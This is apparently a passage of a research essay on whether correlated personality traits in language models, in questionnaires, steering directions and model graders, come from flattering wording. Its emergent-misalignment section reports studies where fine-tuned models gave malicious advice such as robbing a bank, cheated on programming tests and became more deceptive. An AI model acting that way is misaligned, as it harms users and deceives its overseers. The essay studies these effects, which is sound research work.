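A comparison of prompts supports the role of human experience. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance of their answers fell by about 61%. They then calculated a second score from each model's original answers, giving most weight to the items on which disagreement had fallen most. This score correlated with the component at 0.864. Some agreement is likely because both scores use the same original answers. Still, much of the difference between models seems to arise when the prompt leaves unclear whether the respondent is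 a person.

A person who denies having feelings is making a claim about their character, but a language model's denial may only reflect how it was trained to describe itself. Plisiecki and colleagues hypothesize that developers train models both to give agreeable answers and not to present themselves as human. They note, however, that large differences between models from the same company make it doubtful that developers aim for the dimension deliberately.

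### Preferring one end of the scale

A shared component could also arise if models' answers didn't depend on what the items mean. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models for a directional response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item. They used the 300-item IPIP-NEO, in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed.

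Their test compares the average answer to ordinary items with the average answer to reversed items, before any rescoring. An anxious respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so real differences in a trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while a preference for high numbers moves them together. The correlations between the two averages ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five traits in 20,993 people, and from 0.61 to 0.81 in the models.

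The share of systematic variation due to the response bias is (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is this correlation. This share is 81–90% in the models and 9–16% in people. Meyer and colleagues distinguish this bias from social desirability, which would have made models agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things". Their analysis counts desirability as part of the trait, so real traits and desirable responding together account for only the remaining 10–19% of the variation between models.

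This bias can produce correlations between trait scales even when the scales have most of the reversed items needed to balance them. If a fraction *p* of a scale's items is reversed, the score after rescoring contains the trait plus (1 − 2*p*) times the bias. With 40% reversed items, a fifth of the bias remains. Suppose the bias accounts for 85% of the systematic variance when no items are reversed, and the trait for 15%. If the same bias affected both scales, two unrelated traits would then correlate at almost 0.2 with 40% reversed items and at 0.85 with none.

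Neuroticism scores can help show whether a model prefers high numbers or flattering answers. On scales with mostly ordinary items, either preference will make the model seem kind and orderly, but a model that prefers high numbers will also seem anxious, while one that prefers flattering answers will seem calm. Only the combination of kind, orderly and calm is a general factor of personality. An analysis that allows any factor to have either sign, as the questionnaire summaries do, can pick up both patterns.

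The response bias is thus a serious rival explanation for part of the 47.1%. It can't easily explain why the items' desirability predicts their correlations with the component, because the bias doesn't depend on the items' content. The bias may also have been weaker in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, since many of the models they tested were newer and larger than those Meyer and colleagues tested. Most of the models in Meyer and colleagues' study were open models with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the average bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models.

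Passing the usual reliability checks is weak evidence that a language model has the trait a questionnaire is meant to measure. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models answered less consistently when a higher proportion of the items were reversed, with a correlation of −0.95. On scales with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait.

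### A "good assistant" factor

Items about parties and close friends may not suit language models, so a factor across models might look different with more suitable items. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

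The answers gave five factors. One, responsiveness, combined items from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour that Contreras started from, and he describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. It resembles a general factor in its breadth, but guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse unclear requests, was almost unrelated to the other four.

Contreras also tested whether the models' answers matched their behaviour. He collected 2,500 of their responses to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.18 with the human ratings and at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, although the human and model ratings correlated with each other at 0.59. Across all five factors, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average.

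This is similar to the Lund finding that the evaluative factors in self-ratings and peer ratings are unrelated. A model can describe itself as a good assistant without users noticing more of the described behaviour. The highest correlation, 0.40, was for verbosity, which is easy to observe and not very flattering. But with 25 models, even 0.40 is not distinguishable from zero, and the true value for responsiveness could be as high as 0.46. Contreras avoided self-deprecating wording and reversed about half the items, but he did not neutralize them, so his results can't show whether the items on the "good assistant" factor correlate because of flattering wording.

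### Pairs of equally flattering statements

Researchers can pair statements that sound equally good instead of making each statement neutral. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a questionnaire of 30 such pairs from an established set of Big Five items. The respondent uses a seven-point scale to indicate which statement is more accurate and by how much.

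GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every item 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. To check whether the models judge desirability as people do, Okada and colleagues had them rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95. A computer program then paired items that measure different traits but have nearly equal desirability ratings. The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most.

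| Statement | Paired statement | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Accept people as they are. | Enjoy hearing new ideas. | 8.75 and 8.75 |
| Get chores done right away. | Make friends easily. | 8.07 and 8.07 |
| Keep in the background. | Do not like poetry. | 4.70 and 4.63 |
| Get back at others. | Shirk my duties. | 1.03 and 1.03 |

The statements in each pair are still evaluative, but they are nearly equal in desirability. Some matches are less certain than they look. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both received 9.00, the top of the scale, so the ratings can't show whether one is more desirable than the other.

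Okada and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as 50 personas. Each persona had an assigned score on every trait, and the researchers turned these scores into a description by putting phrases such as "very" or "a bit" before the trait words. Every persona answered the 60 statements both singly and in pairs. In each format, it answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to give "a really good impression".

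With single statements, the second instruction moved the scores in the desirable direction for every model and trait, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The other 41 could still differ from zero, because with 50 personas and a strict correction for multiple tests, a shift had to reach about half the standard deviation of the individual changes to count as significant.

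The comparison is a true experiment on motive, which the Lund group attempted with human faking but could not complete convincingly. It also shows that flattering answers depend on the format as well as the instruction. Because the models were explicitly told to give flattering answers, the study doesn't measure how much they give such answers when nobody asks them to.

Scores from the single statements usually agreed better with the personas' assigned traits than scores from the matched pairs, which mostly correlated with those traits at 0.50 or above. Okada and colleagues point out that the pairs produced 30 answers instead of 60, which would reduce precision on its own.

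### Why pairs can't settle the question

Another reason for the cost lies in how the pairs work. In all 30 of them, both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. Suppose that *g* is a respondent's general level in the desirable direction, whether it comes from flattery or from real good character. If both statements depend on their traits with the same weight *a*, the preference between two desirable statements is

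*a* × (trait 1 + *g*) − *a* × (trait 2 + *g*) = *a* × (trait 1 − trait 2).

Comparing the two items in a pair cancels most of the general level, *g*, when the items have similar weights on it. The pairs can therefore show that a persona is kinder than it is orderly, but reveal little about whether it is both or neither. Unequal weights would preserve some of *g*.

This helps anyone who wants to stop respondents from raising all their scores at once, but it makes it harder to test where the general factor comes from, because the format suppresses a real general trait as well as an evaluative one. Rewritten items don't have this limitation, since respondents still rate each one separately. The cancellation also makes it harder to interpret the earlier study of job candidates by Pelt and colleagues, in which the general factor still appeared in a forced-choice format. If their statements had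 been paired in this way, even a general factor that reflected a real trait should have become weaker.

The assigned personas add a further difficulty because their traits are correlated. Okada and colleagues drew the trait scores from a distribution with the human correlations in the 2010 meta-analysis by Van der Linden and colleagues, so that the personas would resemble real people. With neuroticism reversed, these correlations average 0.31, and their first principal component explains about 45% of the variance.

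The personas therefore had a general factor before any model answered an item. A model that followed the descriptions perfectly would reproduce this factor, even if its answers did not depend on how flattering the items were. The correlations among the assigned traits also explain some of the accuracy lost with pairs. If the pairs measured the differences between traits perfectly but did not measure the general level at all, their scores would correlate with the assigned traits at about 0.74. With independent traits, this limit would be about 0.89.

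The study's main measure can't detect a change in the correlations between traits either. It divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas, so for a given average it is largest when all personas shift by the same amount, which leaves the correlations unchanged. The method for estimating the trait scores also starts from the assumption that the five traits are independent and doesn't estimate their correlations. Others could correlate the estimated scores in Okada and colleagues' published data and compare the result with the assigned correlations.

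### The missing test with neutral items

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave language models neutralized items and examined the factor structure of their answers. A model could take such a test with existing materials, answering the English Neutralized Big Five Inventory and the original items in separate conversations. Giving the model personas with independently assigned traits would make the result easier to interpret, because if trait scores correlated on the original items but not on the neutral ones, the correlations could not have come from the assignment. Both versions would need equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items so that a preference for high or low numbers would cancel out.

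Testing default answers across models would be harder. With 50 independent models, a single correlation of 0.27 has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.51, and models from the same developer are not independent. A fall from 0.27 to 0.09, as in the 2013 Lund experiment, could easily go undetected. Personas avoid this limit because one model can play thousands of them, but the result would then apply to how that model portrays people, not to how models differ.

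## Value-laden words in trait prompts, probes and graders

Questionnaire answers show only how a model describes itself. To try to avoid flattering self-description, researchers can also look for a trait in a model's internal activations. But they usually find the trait by prompting the model with trait words, which can be as flattering or unflattering as any questionnaire item. The directions they find in the activations for different traits may then resemble one another for the same reason that Big Five scales correlate.

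### From a trait word to a direction

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word it processes. In the open model Qwen 2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, and the difference between two points as a direction.

Chen and colleagues set out an automated way to find trait directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to both poles of each Big Five trait:

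1. The researchers give a description of the trait to a strong language model. From it, that model writes five pairs of instructions, 40 questions and a grading rubric. One instruction in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers record its activations.
3. The researchers average the activations for each kind of instruction and subtract one average from the other. The result is the trait direction.
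4. To test the direction, they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers the remaining questions. This is called steering. A grader model then scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait.

Adding the careless direction at strength 1 raised the answers' carelessness score from 2.8 without steering to 83.8. The self-interested direction had a much smaller effect, raising the self-interest score from 7.7 to 20.8 even at strength 2.

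### Where praise and blame enter

The description of a trait can itself be evaluative. Feng and colleagues call the poles of conscientiousness "dependable" and "careless", labels as clearly positive and negative as the wording of any questionnaire item. They define the careless pole much more favorably, as "Spontaneous, flexible, and less concerned with details". A model that writes instructions from this material could produce quite different results depending on whether it follows the label or the definition.

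Value-laden words can also enter through the contrasting instructions. The example that Feng and colleagues print is fairly balanced. For the trait "consistent", one instruction asks for "traditional and established methods" and the other for "innovative and novel approaches", and a sensible person could prefer either. The prompts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) are less balanced. For politeness, one prompt is "Respond diplomatically to criticism from a colleague" and its opposite begins "Reply bluntly". Someone who preferred direct speech would have written "evasively" instead of "diplomatically" and "frankly" instead of "bluntly". The resulting steering direction therefore mixes indirectness with approval.

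The rubric can also add evaluation, because a grader looking for carelessness may count any poor answer as careless. The questions can add it too, as in Feng and colleagues' example of asking how the model would prepare for an important job interview the next morning. Improvising looks like a failure there, but it would look harmless if the question were about a free afternoon.

### The geometry of a shared component

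The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that each trait direction has length 1 and consists of a good–bad part and a part of its own:

kind = *b* × good + √(1 − *b*²) × kindness content

orderly = *b* × good + √(1 − *b*²) × order content

"Good" is a direction of length 1 that both traits share, and the two content directions are at right angles to it and to each other. For directions of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their parts. Every product is zero except *b* × *b*, so

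cosine = *b*².

This is the formula for the correlation between two scales in the enhancement model, with directions in place of scores.

| Good–bad part, *b* | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 50° |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 85° |
| 0 | 0 | 90° |

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two directions entangled if they are not at right angles, because moving along one then also changes the position along the other. If the directions for order and kindness are similar, steering a model towards order would also make it kinder, and a monitor for cruelty might react to untidiness.

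In the model above, subtracting the good–bad part from every direction reduces the cosine to zero, whether "good" came from the wording of the prompts or from a real tendency of the model to be kind and orderly together. The subtraction uses only the directions, which are the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

How researchers estimate the good–bad direction also matters. If they use the average of the five trait directions and remove it from each, the five remainders must add up to zero. When these remainders are equally long, their pairwise cosines average −0.25, so the traits would look slightly opposed merely because of the arithmetic.

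A separately measured direction avoids this, but "good" has several meanings. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) extracted a direction from good and bad news in three small models. Adding it made the answers to between 92% and 100% of 50 neutral prompts more positive in tone. Answers with a more positive tone are not necessarily better, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* cites earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests.

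Rebuilding the directions from rewritten prompts is more informative because it changes the suspected cause. If neutral prompts reduce *b* from 0.8 to 0.3, the cosine between kind and orderly should fall from 0.64 to 0.09. If the link does not depend on praise in the prompts, the cosine should stay near 0.64.

### Published directions do not share one good–bad axis

Feng and colleagues describe their directions as approximately at right angles, but some of their cosines are large:

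| Pair of directions | Cosine | Sign if one good–bad axis dominated |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 | Positive |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 | Positive |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | Negative |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 | Negative |

The first three pairs fit the evaluative account, but the last contradicts it, since "outgoing" is usually praise and "careless" is criticism. Because outgoing is that close to careless and calm is that far from it, the cosine between outgoing and calm can be at most about 0.09. These directions therefore don't form the pattern of a general factor, in which all the desirable poles resemble one another.

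Feng and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a stereotype of outgoing people as impulsive. Alternatively, the directions may partly measure distance from the model's usual behaviour. Without steering, its answers scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but only 45.4 for outgoing, 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. Instructions to be outgoing, nervous or careless all require a change of style, and that change could link the three directions regardless of how desirable the traits are.

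Similar directions also had less similar effects than their cosines suggest. Steering towards nervousness at strength 2 raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. If the two directions are about equally long, their cosine of 0.601 means that this steering included the careless direction at a strength of about 1.2. Steering with the careless direction alone raised carelessness by 81 points at strength 1. The shared part of the two directions therefore seems to contribute little to careless behaviour, unless the rest of the nervous direction suppresses that behaviour.

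A safety test fits the idea of a single good–bad axis even less well. Feng and colleagues steered a model at strength 1 and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Without steering, it complied 25.3% of the time. Steering towards inventiveness raised the rate by 4.5 percentage points, about as much as steering towards carelessness (3.8), while steering towards nervousness lowered it by 4.2 points. Averaged over the five traits, steering towards the desirable poles made the model slightly less safe, and steering towards the undesirable poles made it slightly safer. These differences are small and some may be noise, but they give no sign that desirable traits make the model safer.

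### Two main axes in 385 trait directions

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, built directions for 385 trait scales in Qwen 2.5-7B by having the model answer as characters at each pole of a scale. The first principal component of the directions explained 37% of their variance and concerned competence, with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy. The second explained 22% and concerned warmth, with scales such as friendly–unfriendly and kind–cruel.

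If all the directions shared a strong common part, warmth and competence should have appeared together on the first component. They appeared separately, which counts against a single dominant good–bad axis. But both components run from good to bad, so evaluation may still be important in two forms. An analyst can also rotate the axes, as with the Big Five. An axis halfway between competence and warmth would run from generally good to generally bad and explain 29.5% of the variance, the average of 37% and 22%. A general axis is therefore a possible description of these data, though not the strongest one.

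Geng and colleagues compared the relations among the directions with those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters and found a correlation of 0.765. But human raters also praise and blame, so a model could match them partly by reproducing their halo effect. The same problem affects a test with film and television dialogue, in which the model's trait profiles of 256 characters had a median correlation of 0.328 with human ratings. A model that recognized only whether a character was good or bad would still produce a positive correlation.

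Geng and colleagues usually paired the trait in a prompt with a character, such as one "known for being cunning", because the model often failed to express negative traits when the prompt contained only the trait word. Adding a character improved the match with human ratings from 0.635 to 0.775 on 220 scales where they could compare methods.

Characters may have helped the model express each trait more fully, but they are also known for other traits. Someone playing a famous schemer may be cold and deceitful as well as cunning. Geng and colleagues also chose the characters from the same human ratings that they later used for comparison, so the directions could partly reflect human correlations between traits. The figure of 0.635 is therefore the safer estimate of what the trait words alone evoke.

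### Other ways of extracting directions

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to find the direction in a model's activations that best predicts each Big Five score. The directions had little overlap, but the traits could still have a large shared part in the model, because regression gives more weight to what distinguishes each trait from the others and less to what they share. For example, if five traits vary independently, there is little noise, and simple subtraction gives directions with cosines of 0.64, then regression would give directions with cosines of about −0.22.

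Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, used labelled dialogues instead of instructions. They computed a direction for each trait as the difference between the average activations on 5,000 dialogues labelled high and 5,000 labelled low. They report that the five directions occupy a shared space with few dimensions. Any five directions span at most five dimensions, so this does not show that they have one component in common. The dialogues could also contain as much praise and blame as prompts do.

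### What a direction shares with its competitor

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) tested whether a direction has the effect its name suggests. In three open models, Xu and Sun built one direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each direction by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons. A grader then scored every answer for both frameworks from 0 to 1.

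Xu and Sun measured selectivity, the change in the intended score minus the change in the competing score. Telling a model which framework to use gave a selectivity between 0.75 and 1. In the main experiment, steering with either direction changed both scores in much the same way, and average selectivity stayed below 0.083. At the weaker steering strength, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs of answers were identical word for word.

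Only 5–8% of each direction's squared length distinguished the two frameworks, which implies a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the directions. Most of the rest resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less, and steering with them did separate the two tones.

The result shows that prompts can give directions with different names a large shared component, but not that this component is evaluative, since the behavior requested in both instructions is respectable. Contrasting a trait with its opposite, as Feng and colleagues do, should also remove much of what Xu and Sun found, because the prompts for the trait and its opposite both include a request to adopt a manner. But subtracting "careless" from "dependable" would keep the evaluation, because one word is praise and the other is blame.

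### Emergent misalignment

Some links between undesirable behaviours appear without any trait words in a prompt. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, education, careers, money, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, they trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested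 robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The misalignment does not seem to depend on a villainous tone in the wrong answers, which a language model had written to order. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, and there the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so it has no villainous text to copy.

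The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers written by people, misalignment was below 1% unless the model also became incoherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed harmful training examples with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of its six models became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

### Shared features and separate behaviours

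Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on text by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

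Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found something similar in smaller models, according to Wang and colleagues. They subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it improved many different misaligned models. In related work by Turner and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

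These experiments are strong evidence that a common internal cause can connect different kinds of bad behaviour, but weaker evidence for a single scale from good to bad. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could increase errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. In another experiment, models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

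Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened persona features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models. Steering a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which are the features' likely origin.

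Wording and personality are harder to separate in a language model. The model learns from text in which villains are often cruel, deceitful and reckless at once, and it may reproduce that combination in its own behavior. The link between these traits would then be a real property of the model, even though it began as a habit in how people describe others.

### What the test questions and grader contribute

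Wang and colleagues asked the trained models the same 44 questions and used the same grader for all of them, so the difference between models trained on correct and incorrect answers must come from training. An overly strict grader could raise all the scores, but it would not by itself create a difference between the two groups.

The questions and the grader affect how broad and unified the misalignment looks. Five of the 44 questions concern power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and three ask for opinions about humans. These questions encourage a model that leans slightly towards villainy to play the part fully. The main score also combines malice, illegality and unethical advice into one number, which can't show whether they rise together, so the separate profiles are more informative.

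The direction that Soligo and colleagues found depends on a similar judgement, because someone or something first had to sort the answers into aligned and misaligned. The direction will contain whatever distinguishes the two groups, including a sinister style. Removing it improved other models, which suggests that it also contains a cause of the misaligned behaviour.

### Halo in model graders

Model graders may give correlated trait scores even when the traits are unrelated in the answers. In a halo effect, a grader's overall impression of an answer affects each separate score, so a rude answer might also get a low score for order. This could affect the directions themselves in the pipeline of Geng and colleagues, who kept only answers that a grader rated above 70 or below 30 for a trait. If the grader scores rude answers as lazy, more of them will enter the "lazy" average.

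The closest published test concerns essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit, measured how far a grader's scores for different qualities of an essay still correlate after a statistical adjustment for the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. In the first analysis, this remaining correlation averaged 0.264, with four judges above the more halo-prone human value and eight below it. The human and model graders had not scored the same qualities, however, so the audit repeated the comparison with matching ones:

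| Essay set | Model graders, range | Model graders, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The models had less halo than most of the human raters, but a typical model grader in this test could still produce a correlation of about 0.20 on its own, which is the average correlation between Big Five scales in people. It is unknown whether graders of personality have as much halo as graders of essays.

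A grader that agrees with human raters can still show a halo effect, because human raters show it too. On 200 answers, the ratings from the grader that Feng and colleagues used correlated at 0.91 on average with those of three experts, but the experts may have shared the grader's bias.

Some researchers ask the grader about one quality at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs. This stops the grader from adjusting one score to fit another. But the grader still reads the whole answer each time, so its general impression can influence every score.

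### A proposed experiment

No published study appears to have built trait directions from prompts matched for desirability, so the following design is a proposal. It combines the Lund rewriting method, Peabody's crossed words, and Xu and Sun's competing-target test.

Researchers would first write an evaluative and a neutral version of the instructions for each Big Five trait. For conscientiousness, the evaluative version might contrast "You are dependable and well organized" with "You are careless and sloppy". The neutral version might contrast "You make a plan and keep to it" with "You start at once and change course as you go". People would rate how desirable each instruction sounds, without knowing its purpose. Each version would need many phrasings, because any one pair differs in more than tone.

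The researchers would then build a direction from each version. The model in the geometry section predicts the following cosines if rewriting reduces *b* from 0.8 to 0.3:

| Directions compared | Praise links the traits | The link does not depend on praise | Rewriting replaces the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two traits, both evaluative | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two traits, both neutral | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
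| Two traits, one of each version | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| One trait, both versions | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The last row shows whether the rewriting succeeded or produced a different trait. Noise would lower all these values, so the researchers should build every direction twice, from separate questions, and check that the two versions agree.

The second part would apply Peabody's method to *careful*, *timid*, *bold* and *reckless*. The researchers would subtract the same plain prompt from all four, then combine the results:

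caution = careful + timid − bold − reckless

evaluation = careful + bold − timid − reckless

Both combinations cancel the effect of the general request to play a part. Other sets, such as *thrifty*, *stingy*, *generous* and *extravagant*, would give their own evaluation directions. If these all point the same way, the model has one general good–bad direction. Otherwise, the approval in "careful" differs from the approval in "generous", and a single factor is a poor description.

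The third part would steer the model with each direction and measure its behavior. A program could measure caution by how often the model asks for confirmation before deleting a file, order by how many steps of a plan it completes in sequence, and kindness by how much of a shared budget it gives to a partner. No grader would need to decide whether an answer was good, reckless or kind. As in the work of Xu and Sun, this part would test every direction on every task, to compare the effect of "orderly" on order with the effect of "kind" on order.

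| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Neutral directions have low cosines and still control their own behaviour | Evaluative wording supplied most of the resemblance |
| Neutral directions keep their high cosines | The resemblance has another source, such as real shared content or distance from the model's usual behaviour |
| Neutral directions no longer control their own behaviour | The rewriting lost the traits, so the low cosines are uninformative |
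| Evaluation directions agree across word sets and change checking, order and sharing together | The model has a general good–bad tendency that affects its conduct |
| Evaluation directions agree but change only tone or graders' scores | The model represents praise and blame, with little effect on conduct |

As in the Lund experiments, a fall alone would not show whether the rewriting had removed only praise or also a real general tendency. The evaluation directions can distinguish these cases, because only a real tendency should change the counted behaviour.

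### Deceitfulness and other traits that resist neutral wording

The design would work best for caution, order, sociability and openness to new methods. It would be much harder to apply to deceitfulness, because deceiving someone for gain means making them believe something false at their expense, and an accurate description can hardly leave out that harm. Milder words describe different behaviour. A "discreet" person withholds information, and a "tactful" one may soften it, but neither has to cheat anyone.

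Researchers could describe the act without naming the trait, for example by instructing a model to claim a card that it does not hold. Everyone in poker accepts such bluffs, so the model would make a false statement without the betrayal that makes deceit objectionable. If the model were instead instructed to make a false claim about a customer's savings, the act would be blameworthy again because it would have a victim.

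For harmless differences in candour, an experiment could use *tactful*, *evasive*, *frank* and *blunt* to separate indirectness from approval. There are no approving words for fraud and manipulation, so researchers would have to rely on how models behave after different kinds of training, and count lying, harming and breaking rules separately.
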